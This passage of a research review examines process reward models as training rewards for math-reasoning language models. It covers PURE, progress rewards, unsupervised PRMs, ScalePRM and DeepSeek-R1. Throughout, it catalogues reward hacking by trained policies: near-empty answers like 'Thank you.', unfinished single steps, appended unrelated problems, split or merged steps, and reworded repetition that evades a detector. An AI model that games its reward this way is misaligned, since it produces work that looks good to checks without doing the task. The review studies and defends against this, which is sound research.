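The study makes a fair comparison between two returns built from the same PRM, one using the sum of the step scores and the other their minimum. With the sum, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, whether or not the reward included answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy was about 30%, nearly 10 points below the untrained policy. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, both with and without answer checks. The study's reranking and training gains can't be compared directly, because the reranked solutions came from DeepSeek-7B and the trained policies were Qwen models. PURE's code is public, and researchers reused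 it in 2026 to train policies with other PRMs.

The choice of temperature is harder to assess. Cheng and colleagues report that T = 0.1 beat both 0.01 and 1.0 with the combined reward, but the results they list for 0.1 are the same on every test as those they give elsewhere for the PRM alone.

### How policies hacked PURE

The minimum delayed reward hacking without ending it. When Cheng and colleagues trained with the PRM alone, the share of right answers dropped sharply around step 270 while the PRM's reward went on rising. They saw the same thing in every run that relied only on the PRM. Across all their experiments, they identified three kinds of hacking:

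- **Planning without solving.** This came from the summed return. Asked to compute a trigonometric expression, one policy wrote seven steps that named useful identities and ended by recommending that somebody combine the results. It never calculated anything.
- **Writing everything as one step.** PURE's software starts a new step at each blank line. With an unsuitable baseline, policies stopped leaving blank lines, so the PRM had to score the entire solution at once.
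- **Writing almost nothing.** Policies answered with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response, and the PRM gave these high scores.

The single-step solutions resulted from how the training algorithm judged whether a reward was better than usual. An early version subtracted a baseline, the average reward per step of the other solutions, from every step. If that average is 0.1, a three-step solution loses 0.3 and a ten-step solution loses 1.0, even if their worst steps score the same. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length, so that the number of steps no longer mattered. The baseline can therefore create an incentive to shorten solutions even after a developer has changed the return to remove the incentive to pad them.

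Near-empty answers were the most common outcome of long training with the PRM alone. Cheng and colleagues blame the PRM's design. It scores each step using only the problem and the text so far, so it cannot penalise "Thank you." for being the whole solution. Taking the minimum also contributes, because an additional step can lower a solution's minimum score but never raise it. The safest solution is therefore a very short one that contains nothing to criticise, whereas summed scores reward policies for writing too much.

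Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this in the main experiments. "Thank you." never matches a correct answer, so the policy loses reward for it on those problems and apparently learns to avoid it on the rest.

Checking answers did not prevent collapse in every run. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Shortly before, the policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check accepted them, the PRM did not give them low scores, and the policy broke down within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried using a program that detects repeated text to deny these solutions any reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the program missed.

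### Rewarding progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that the step score should instead measure advantage, which is how much a step changes the chance of reaching a right answer. A step that only repeats the question would then earn about zero.

The chance of success depends on who finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues use a separate model, which they call the prover policy. If Q^μ is the prover's chance of success after a step, the step's progress is

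A^μ = Q^μ after the step − Q^μ before the step

They train a model called a process advantage verifier to predict this progress. In training, the credit for a step is

Q^π + α · A^μ

Q^π is the policy's own chance of success after the step, estimated during training from the outcomes of its solutions, and α is the weight on progress.

Using the policy as its own prover would amount to ordinary outcome-based training with larger updates. Progress would then be Q^π minus V^π, the policy's chance of success before the step, so the credit would be (1 + α) · Q^π − α · V^π. V^π is the same for every step the policy could take next, so subtracting it doesn't change which step gets the most credit.

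The prover should also be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails after any step and a very strong one succeeds after any step, so their success rates show almost no progress from one step to the next. Setlur and colleagues use best-of-K provers, which succeed if any of K attempts is right. Their success probability is 1 − (1 − Q^π)^K, where Q^π is the policy's own success probability. Suppose the policy succeeds 40% of the time after a good step and 20% of the time after a bad one. The gap in success probability between the two steps is 0.20 for the policy itself, 0.28 for a best-of-4 prover, and less than 0.001 for a best-of-32 prover.

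In the conference version of the paper, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, give a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. Up to a constant factor, it is the learning rate times

(variance of A^μ over the policy's possible next steps) + (average of A^μ · A^π)

The variance measures how well the prover distinguishes between steps. The second term measures how much the prover and the policy agree about which steps are good. A prover weaker than the policy can still satisfy both conditions. The theorem assumes exact values of A^μ and Q^π and a policy that learns separately about every situation, so it can guide the choice of prover but guarantees nothing for a trained language model.

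In another experiment, the reward was the prover's chance of success itself instead of the change in it. In several runs, the policy learned to begin every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The line contributes nothing, but it earned a high reward because a capable prover can still solve the problem after it. Three of the four sample solutions in the paper end in wrong answers. When the reward is the change in the prover's chance of success, the same line earns about zero.

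### Results in search and in training

Setlur and colleagues tested their verifier on Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on MATH. At answer time, they mainly tested beam search, in which the policy samples three possible next steps for each partial solution, the verifier scores the results, and the search continues from the highest-scoring ones. Beam search with their verifier was 8 to 10 points more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. Part of that lead comes from the search. When the same verifier only reranked finished solutions from the 9-billion-parameter model, its lead over the ORM was about 4 points at N = 128.

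They used the combined credit to train the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. According to the main text, both models gained more than 7 points over training on outcomes alone and reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. An appendix to the conference version gives slightly lower figures for the 9-billion-parameter model, 6 points and five times as fast. Gao and colleagues got much smaller gains from Clip and Delta.

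The formula for the baseline uses a check against the known answer, but the paper calls the baseline "ORM-RL", and its compute estimate describes an ORM that scores each finished solution. If the baseline used a learned ORM, the result does not show that progress rewards beat a verifiable reward. The policies were also weak by later standards. The smaller one solved about a quarter of the test problems after training, and solutions were limited to 512 tokens.

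Progress rewards seemed to widen the range of problems a policy could solve. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the chance of at least one right answer in N attempts was over 7 percentage points higher than with outcome training, for every N up to 128. At 64 attempts or more, the outcome-trained policy did worse than the fine-tuned policy did before reinforcement learning. Progress rewards can make a promising step more likely even when the solution fails, so the policy keeps exploring it.

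The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies. Each policy overtook it within a few updates, but a verifier trained on that prover and then left unchanged remained useful throughout training. The experiments did not include provers that improve alongside the policy.

The verifier needs about ten times as much training data as an ORM because it judges every step. Setlur and colleagues estimate that using it in reinforcement learning still saved computation overall. Training the smaller policy took 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, while the baseline needed 5.9 × 10¹⁸ to reach the same accuracy.

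### A guarantee that depends on the sum

The conference version links progress rewards to a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. The theorem says that adding a reward for the change in some quantity from one situation to the next never alters which policy is best. It applies when the return adds up those changes over all later steps. For progress under a prover, the sum telescopes:

A^μ for step k + … + A^μ for the last step = Correct − V^μ

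Correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and V^μ is the prover's chance of success before step k. That chance does not depend on the policy's next step, so the summed progress rewards would only repeat the information in the answer check. They would be safe, but their only benefit would be to reduce noise.

The update in *Rewarding Progress* credits a step for its own progress but not for the progress of later steps. This gives the policy new information, but the theorem's protection no longer applies. In the earlier algebra and geometry example, suppose the prover is the model that completes the solutions. Starting with algebra then has a progress of −0.25, and starting with geometry has a progress of +0.25. Suppose also that the policy has already learned the algebraic step that guarantees success. The credit is then 1 − 0.25α for starting with algebra and 0.6 + 0.25α for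 starting with geometry. Once α exceeds 0.8, training favours geometry, the worse choice.

Setlur and colleagues used an α of 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger one. Their policies still improved, so such conflicts were probably rare or mild. In the example, the second term of the lower bound is negative because the prover and the policy rank the starts differently. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a prover whose rankings mostly match the policy's, but this may change as the policy learns.

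### What each formula credits to one step

The table compares the formulas on an invented five-step solution with a wrong answer. To make the comparison possible, each PRM score also serves as the prover's chance of success after that step, and that chance is 0.50 at the start. The last four columns show the credit each formula gives a step, with a weight of 1 and before subtracting any baseline.

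| Step | PRM score | Sum | Delta | Minimum | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the equation | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| 2. Restates the equation | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3. Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 4. Simplifies the result | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 5. States the wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy restates the equation a second time, the summed return of the first step rises from 2.40 to 3.20. The step's credit stays the same under the other three formulas, so none of them rewards a policy for padding its solutions without limit.

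The formulas treat the restatement differently. Delta gives it as much credit as the step that set up the equation. Clipping the scores at 0.70 first would change the Delta column to 0, 0, −0.50, −0.40 and 0, removing the reward for both the restatement and the setup. The minimum gives the first three steps equal credit, so it doesn't distinguish the slip from the correct steps before it. Progress is the only formula that rewards the setup, ignores the restatement and penalises the slip.

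That precision depends on accurate estimates. Progress is the difference between two predictions, so an error in either one changes the reward. If the verifier wrongly predicted a 90% chance of success after the restatement, that step would earn +0.10, and a policy could learn to write whatever caused the error. The policy could not collect this reward indefinitely, because the predicted chance of success cannot exceed 100%.

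Limiting the total reward removes the incentive to pad, but a policy can still exploit steps that the PRM misjudges. The clearest evidence comes from PURE's runs with the PRM alone, where taking the minimum step score kept the total within the range of a single score, yet the policies still learned to write "Thank you." The experiments with Clip, Delta and progress rewards always included a reward for the final outcome, so they do not show whether those formulas would prevent reward hacking in training on step scores alone.

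## Does the better reranker make the better training reward?

Answering this question requires testing at least two reward models on fixed solutions, then training the same starting policy with each. The few studies that have done so suggest that offline scores, such as best-of-N accuracy or ProcessBench F1, poorly predict how well a reward model works in training. In the closest comparison, two PRMs that reranked equally well had very different effects when used to train policies. In another, the PRM that was worse at finding errors produced the better policy.

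### Two equal rerankers in training

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) built two PRMs from the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the same PRM800K solutions. The supervised PRM learned from the human step labels, while the unsupervised one used no labels for steps or final answers.

To train the unsupervised PRM, the researchers used the original language model as a judge. They put a plus sign after each step of a solution up to a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error, and measured how probable the model found each sign. The score for the claim that step j is the first error is

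log p₁⁺ + … + log p_{j−1}⁺ + log p_j⁻

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after a given step. Suppose the model gives a plus a probability of 90%, 80% and 30% after three successive steps. The claim that the third step is the first error then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, compared with 0.22 for the claim that there is no error. The model reads about 13 marked solutions in a row, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. The PRM learns to choose error positions that score well in this joint reading, but judges solutions one at a time once trained.

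The unsupervised PRM averages 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the original model judging each solution separately. The Qwen team's PRM, trained on human labels, averages 56.5.

For the reranking test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each problem in MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems. Average accuracy was 60.0% with the supervised PRM and 60.1% with the unsupervised one. Eight PRMs from other groups scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, and a perfect reranker would have scored 69.1%. Results on a single benchmark often varied by about a percentage point between random seeds, so this test could not distinguish between any of the ten PRMs.

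Gadetsky and colleagues then trained three policies on the harder MATH problems with the public code for PURE, which rewards a solution by roughly its lowest step score. They changed only the reward source and ran each combination with three random seeds for up to 532 training steps. The table shows average single-answer accuracy on the same three benchmarks. "Some answers" means the policy also received a verifiable reward on a tenth of the problems.

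| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward only | 52.6% | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| Supervised PRM | collapsed | 45.8%* | collapsed |
| Supervised PRM + some answers | collapsed | 46.5%* | 47.2%* |
| Unsupervised PRM | 54.3% | 47.3% | 48.6%* |
| Unsupervised PRM + some answers | 54.1% | 47.2% | 48.2%* |

\* At least one run collapsed before the end of training.

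With the supervised PRM as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began hacking the reward within 50 training steps. With the unsupervised PRM, it finished training with no sign of hacking and ended 1.7 points ahead of the policy trained on verifiable rewards. The lead was 4.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. With three seeds, the 0.9-point lead is too small to mean much.

The starred figures are generous because, when a run collapsed, the team tested the last copy of the policy saved before the collapse. They saved a copy every 50 steps. The 45.8% for the supervised PRM is the accuracy available to a developer who stops in time. It is 2.6 points better than training on verifiable rewards, so this PRM was a useful training reward for the smaller policy until the policy learned to exploit it. A developer could apply the same rule without an answer key, because a collapse showed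 up as a sudden rise in reward and KL divergence and, usually, a drop in length. But runs that collapsed before step 50 had no saved copy to test. This happened to one of the three runs behind the 47.2% figure, so that average covers two seeds.

Adding some verifiable rewards did not reliably delay the collapse. With the supervised PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier with verifiable rewards than without them. But in the main PURE experiments, the same proportion of checked answers was enough to prevent hacking.

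### Why one PRM lasted longer

Qwen2.5-7B learned to hack both PRMs, but in different ways. With the supervised PRM, it began around step 30 to write empty or almost empty answers, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. In some runs it later switched to continuing the instructions, with text such as "If you need to use variables or special functions, define them clearly".

With the unsupervised PRM, the policy started hacking the reward around training step 100. It wrote one correct opening step and stopped. Asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, but solved neither equation. The PRM gave this a score of 0.99, which is defensible as a judgment of that step, but the policy had stopped solving problems.

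The two PRMs differed in both their labels and their training method. To separate these effects, Gadetsky and colleagues used the unsupervised PRM to label the PRM800K solutions, then trained a third PRM on those labels with the ordinary supervised method. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with this third PRM, the policy wrote its whole solution as a single long step instead of giving empty answers. The solution in the published example is correct. They conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the labels. They suggest that a PRM may overfit to patterns in human labels, but they did not identify the patterns and tested only one policy.

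Human labels cannot be the whole explanation, because PURE's own PRM was also trained on PRM800K. When it was the only reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy held up until around step 270. The supervised PRM in the newer study failed in less than a fifth as many steps, with the same policy, public code and softmax temperature.

One known difference is the starting model. PURE's PRM was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized model, while the newer one was trained from a larger general-purpose model by freezing most of its weights and training a small set of added ones. A PRM that starts from the same model as the policy might also judge the policy's text more reliably. The order of the training problems may also matter, since Gadetsky and colleagues turned off a code option that controls it. Nobody has tested these explanations. Since two PRMs trained on the same human labels can differ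 this much, one comparison between a supervised and an unsupervised PRM is weak evidence that unsupervised PRMs are generally harder to hack.

### High scores with almost no right answers

The two PRMs with the highest best-of-8 scores in that study came from Skywork and the Qwen team. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies with the same Qwen PRM, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, with the PRM's score as the only reward. A solution's score was the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest step score for Qwen, so the policy couldn't raise its reward simply by accumulating scores over many steps.

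With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Like the "Thank you." that policies wrote under PURE, this sentence contains no error for a PRM to penalize.

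The policy trained with the Skywork PRM wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of its higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely changed PRM scores in their earlier tests. The untrained policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared is

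(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

The remaining 57% persisted when the wording changed, but the policy still solved almost none of its training problems. The PRM may therefore have been rewarding longer or more complicated mathematical content rather than better reasoning.

This experiment made hacking especially likely. The small policy almost never solved an AIME problem, so it produced few correct solutions for any reward to reinforce, but it could change its style on every problem. On easier problems, it would have had a better chance of raising its reward by solving more of them. The experiment also had no verifiable reward to penalize vacuous answers. The results therefore show that ordinary training can exploit serious weaknesses in these PRMs, but not how quickly a stronger policy would do so on problems it can partly solve.

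### The weaker error detector trained the better policy

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared two PRMs that write their judgments as text. One labels each step as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The other explains its reasoning before each label. Both started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and learned from the same solutions. A 32-billion-parameter model had checked each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, and the researchers took a majority vote on each step.

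The PRM without explanations was better at finding errors, scoring 67.5 on ProcessBench compared with 65.7 for the PRM with explanations. The difference is small, but the PRM without explanations also led by 1.6 to 4.1 points with each of the five other sets of labels the team tried.

The ranking reversed in training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model, then trained it with GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, both with greedy decoding and averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem.

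| Reward | ProcessBench F1 | Greedy answer | Average of 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy) | – | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Verifiable reward | – | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| PRM without explanations | 67.5 | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| PRM with explanations | 65.7 | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The average over 16 samples is steadier than the greedy score, because each AIME test has only 30 problems and one more correct greedy answer adds over three points. On this average, the PRM without explanations produced a slightly worse policy than the verifiable reward, but the PRM with explanations still led by almost four points. In a separate comparison on three of the benchmarks, the PRM without explanations scored 34.0%, only half a point above the 33.5% of an ORM trained on the same data, while the PRM with explanations scored 41.1%.

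ProcessBench tests error detection, but the reward in these runs did not use the step labels directly. The policy received 1 if the PRM's final verdict was "yes" and the answer was in the right format, and 0 otherwise. This had the form of an outcome reward, although the PRM examined the steps before giving its verdict. Testing how often each PRM's final verdict is right would have matched the training reward more closely.

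The judge was also twice as large as the policy and had learned from a model more than twice its size. Its verdicts could pass on some of the larger models' knowledge, which may help explain how training without correct answers could beat training with them. The judge could also reject right answers reached through bad reasoning. The study does not separate these explanations.

The team also tried rewards that used the step labels directly, all with the PRM that gives explanations. The best, which they call selective advantage, skips the update for any step whose label disagrees with the update's direction, so training never makes a wrong step more likely because the solution succeeded, or a sound step less likely because it failed. Selective advantage reached 44.0% on the same three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. The step labels therefore contained useful information,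 but the gain depended on how the reward used them.

Careless formulas and missing format rules led to three kinds of hacking:

- **Appending another problem.** Without format rules, the policy attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem that it had solved correctly. The PRM judged the added problem and gave the whole text full marks. With both PRMs, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Training with the ORM also collapsed, but only after about 400 steps.
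- **Splitting steps.** When 40% of the reward came from the share of steps marked correct, the policy split simple arithmetic into many small steps. A solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later.
- **Merging steps.** When the formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy wrote entire solutions as one step.

The format rules stopped the policy from appending other problems by requiring exactly one answer section and one boxed answer, with nothing after it. A frozen generator doesn't learn from the reward, so it would not learn to append a second solved problem, and best-of-N would probably not have revealed this weakness.

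In the same study, majority voting, a good way to choose answers, made a bad reward. Rahman and colleagues trained a policy by treating the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct. At first, the policy kept pace with one trained on verifiable rewards, but after 150 steps it collapsed because it had learned to write the same wrong answer every time. Majority voting can work on a frozen generator because the generator's wrong answers tend to vary more than its right ones, but training on the vote rewards the policy for repeating the same errors.

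### A reward model that did well in both uses

Some reward models have improved both reranking and training. In Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), *Linking Process to Outcome*, the reward model predicts h_t, the chance that a solution goes fatally wrong at step t, given that all the earlier steps were sound. For a solution with T steps, the chance that it never goes wrong is

S = (1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − h_T)

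Best-of-N ranks solutions by S. In training, the reward for step t is log(1 − h_t). These rewards sum to log S, so the total training reward ranks solutions in the same order as the reranker. No step can have a positive reward, so the policy can't increase its total reward by padding a solution with extra steps. The formula doesn't prevent the policy from collapsing into very short answers, but this did not happen in the reported run.

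The researchers trained this model and two alternatives on *Math-Shepherd* data. One alternative was an ordinary PRM, and the other was PQM, which learns to rank the steps within a solution by quality. For each model, the table shows best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 and the average accuracy on six benchmarks of a policy trained with that model's rewards and no verifiable rewards. For comparison, majority voting reached 44.8% on MATH500, and training on verifiable rewards reached an average of 43.7% on the six benchmarks.

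| Reward model | Best-of-128 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 54.6% | 36.9% |
| PQM | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Conditional reward model | 56.6% | 48.5% |

The best reranker was also the best training reward, but it led PQM by less than a point in reranking and almost 12 points in training. The reranking figures come from 3-billion-parameter reward models choosing among answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas the trained policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table therefore compares methods, and its two columns may not come from the same copies of each reward model.

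The training comparison also put the alternatives at a disadvantage by summing their step scores. Both led to long, repetitive solutions, as summed scores often do. PQM also learns only how to rank the steps within a solution, which leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined, and the sum depends heavily on that level. PURE, which avoids the sum, averaged 42.2% on the same benchmarks without verifiable rewards, much closer to the new method.

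One of the six benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, also inflates the conditional reward model's lead over verifiable rewards. The policy trained with the conditional reward model solved 13 of the 30 problems, compared with 9 for the policy trained on verifiable rewards. Without this benchmark, the average lead falls from 4.9 to 3.2 points. A policy trained on both rewards solved 10 of the AIME problems, which suggests that much of the difference there was chance.

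In another experiment, Zhang, Shan and colleagues replaced the reward log(1 − h_t) with 1 − h_t. This did not affect the reward model's predictions, and therefore its ability to rerank, but the trained policy's average accuracy fell from 48.5% to 36.8%. If the figures are right, this is the most direct evidence that reranking accuracy alone cannot determine how well a reward model trains a policy.

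The results for the changed formula call for caution, however. On four of the six benchmarks, they are identical to those from a different experiment that replaced the ordinary PRM's scores with their logarithms, so one set may contain a copying error. The paper also reports that the policy's answers became very short, although a sum of positive scores would normally encourage longer ones.

### Which errors matter in each use

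*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) argues that PRMs should above all avoid accepting wrong steps. In PRM800K, 73% of step labels are positive although most of the solutions are wrong, and PRMs trained on such data tend to accept wrong steps. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgments, the Qwen PRM accepted 69% of wrong steps.

For best-of-N, they prove that accepting wrong solutions does more lasting damage than rejecting right ones. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects whole solutions, and best-of-N returns an accepted one. If the generator is right with probability p and the judge accepts every right solution and a fraction α of wrong ones, accuracy for large N approaches

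p / ( p + (1 − p) · α )

Drawing more samples cannot raise accuracy above this limit. If the judge instead rejects some correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, accuracy still approaches 100%, though more slowly.

Agrawal and colleagues extend this argument to training, where it is less secure. If a judge accepts a fraction α of wrong solutions and rejects a fraction β of right ones, a right solution earns an average reward of 1 − β and a wrong one earns α. The difference, 1 − α − β, initially pushes the policy towards right solutions, and both kinds of error reduce it equally. In the following invented example, the generator is right 40% of the time.

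| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted (α) | 5% | 20% |
| Right solutions rejected (β) | 40% | 5% |
| Best-of-N accuracy for large N | 89% | 76% |
| Difference in average reward | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Difference divided by the reward's standard deviation | 1.24 | 1.50 |

The strict judge is the better reranker, but the lenient one initially gives a stronger training signal, even after GRPO's normalisation. This assumes that the judge's errors are random. If the lenient judge always accepts a certain kind of wrong solution, the policy can learn to write that kind more often, so α rises during training. The strict judge might therefore be the better training reward in a long run.

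The PRISM method retrains the Qwen PRM on pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same text, so that it learns to score the right step higher. To get more pairs without new labels, PRISM also treats a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step, since it comes too early even though it may be true. PRISM cut the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69% to 47%, but the share of right steps rejected rose from 4% to 13%. ProcessBench F1 hardly changed on grade-school problems and fell by about two points on OlympiadBench.

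The retrained PRM (PRISM) was better than the original at weighted voting over several answers, on both mathematics and programming problems. It was also the better reward for training Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, where the policy reached 42.5% accuracy, compared with 31.2% using the original PRM. On the other five benchmarks, the PRISM-trained policy did better on two and worse on two, and both policies scored zero on the fifth, AIME.

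Both policies scored very low on MATH500, with 15.8% after training with PRISM and 14.2% with the original PRM. The instruction-tuned version of the same model reached 67% when Gadetsky and colleagues used a PRM to choose among eight of its answers. Differences in the starting model and the number of answers explain some of this gap, but the PRISM study includes no results for the untrained policy. The policy trained with PRISM may be better than the one trained with the original PRM but still poor.

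### When finer scores made training worse

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a reward model using worked solutions by experts, who may be people or stronger language models. The reward model learns to score the experts' solutions, and any policy solutions that reach the same answers, higher than policy solutions with different answers and expert solutions with deliberately added errors. Training alternates between the reward model and the policy, so the reward model keeps learning from the policy's latest output.

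The method compares the policy's answer with the expert's, which is much the same as checking it against an answer key. It therefore relies more on correct answers than the unsupervised PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues does, although the researchers present it as learning without an external check on answers.

Reranking 16 answers with the reward model improved accuracy by up to 17.4 points. The model also found the step where reasoning first failed with up to 86.1% accuracy. Training the policy with the best version of the reward model gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions in seven of nine combinations of policy and benchmark.

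Fanconi and colleagues compared training rewards that scored every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. Scoring only the last token worked best for training in seven of the nine combinations. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with that reward, 78.8% with a score for every fifteenth token and 38.4% with a score for every token. Fine-tuning on the expert solutions gave 70.1%. The researchers suggest that dense scores help to locate errors but are harder to train on reliably.

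This fits the results for *ScalePRM*'s written verdict and for the conditional reward model. In both, the policy's total reward came from a judgment of the whole solution, even though the reward model had learned to assess its parts. A reranker also judges whole solutions, so its score may carry over to training more easily when developers use it as a single reward for the whole solution. Selective advantage is a partial exception because it uses step labels to decide which parts of a solution to update, but the verdict on the whole solution still determines the direction and size of each update.

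### How far to trust an offline score

A very poor reranker is unlikely to be a good training reward, and the studies that proposed new reward models mostly found improvements in both reranking and training. But researchers are more likely to publish a method that succeeds at both, so these results probably overstate the correlation between the two. Each study also trained policies with only a few reward models, too few to estimate that correlation reliably for PRMs.

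Among PRMs that already rerank well, the offline scores in these studies do little to predict which will work better as training rewards. Best-of-8 is too coarse to separate them. ProcessBench separates them more clearly, but it tests a skill that may not matter when the PRM is used as a training reward. Neither test includes much of the text that policies write once they start to exploit a reward.

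Developers could add such text to offline tests. A PRM intended for training should give low scores to a blank answer, a correct first step with nothing after it, a solution to a different problem, and a solution that repeats itself. These checks are easy to run and would have exposed several of the failures above, but they cover only known tricks. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend testing a PRM in actual reinforcement learning before relying on it. The trial has to be long enough to catch late failures. A 50-step run would have exposed the failure of Gadetsky and colleagues' supervised PRM on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but missed its collapse on the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which came several hundred steps into training.

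## Do process rewards add anything when final answers can already be checked?

Small-scale experiments suggest that process rewards help even when final answers can be checked. With policies of up to about 7 billion parameters, several methods that use step scores have beaten training on answer checks alone by 2 to 10 points. However, DeepSeek, which carried out one of the best-known large training runs, tried PRMs and abandoned them. Process rewards could raise final accuracy, reduce the training steps needed to reach the same accuracy, or improve the reasoning behind correct answers, and the evidence differs for each.

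### DeepSeek-R1's verdict

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its first widely used reasoning model, lists PRMs among its "unsuccessful attempts". It gives three reasons:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling does not scale.
3. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training process.

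DeepSeek reports that a PRM is good at reranking answers and can help guide a search. But in its experiments with large-scale reinforcement learning, DeepSeek found that these advantages were limited compared with the extra computation the PRM required.

The first two reasons matter more for reasoning models than for the policies in earlier studies. In one of the report's sample solutions, the policy squares an equation twice, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach. But a PRM whose training labels mark everything after the first error as wrong may penalize the recovery too. One response, proposed in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), is to score whole thoughts instead of steps.

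DeepSeek published no accuracy figures or training curves from its PRM runs to support its verdict. It also did not describe the PRM or the formula that turned its scores into a reward, so readers can't tell whether it added up the step scores, which made training collapse in other groups' experiments. DeepSeek cites the overoptimisation study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton for its claim that reward hacking is inevitable, but that study tested reward models that score whole answers. The reward hacking that DeepSeek documents came from a model of human preferences. DeepSeek also says that its failures do not show that these approaches cannot work.

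The report does show that answer checks can produce a large gain without a PRM. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. Training took 10,400 training steps with 512 solutions each, about 5.3 million in all, and the length limit was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. A PRM would have had to score every step of every solution, which helps explain the concern about added computation. But without a matching run that included a PRM, these results don't show whether step scores would have made the gain larger or faster.

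Other leading developers seem to have made the same choice. In February 2025, Cui and colleagues observed that the leading models relied mainly on verifiable rewards and had not shown meaningful progress with step-level rewards.

### What answer checks already teach

Training on final answers also teaches a policy to judge reasoning steps. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with answer checks alone and tested it on ProcessBench during training. Its ability to find errors improved together with its accuracy, and on the easier problems it improved faster, mostly within the first 80 training steps.

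Large reasoning models do better on this test than specialised PRMs. When prompted to check each step, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 83.7, while Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of this advantage, since DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on worked solutions, so the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B is cleaner evidence.

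Feng and colleagues argue that solving problems and judging solutions are linked skills. By their counts, R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem itself, and 69% when it could not. Problem difficulty probably explains part of that gap, because solutions to hard problems are also harder to judge.

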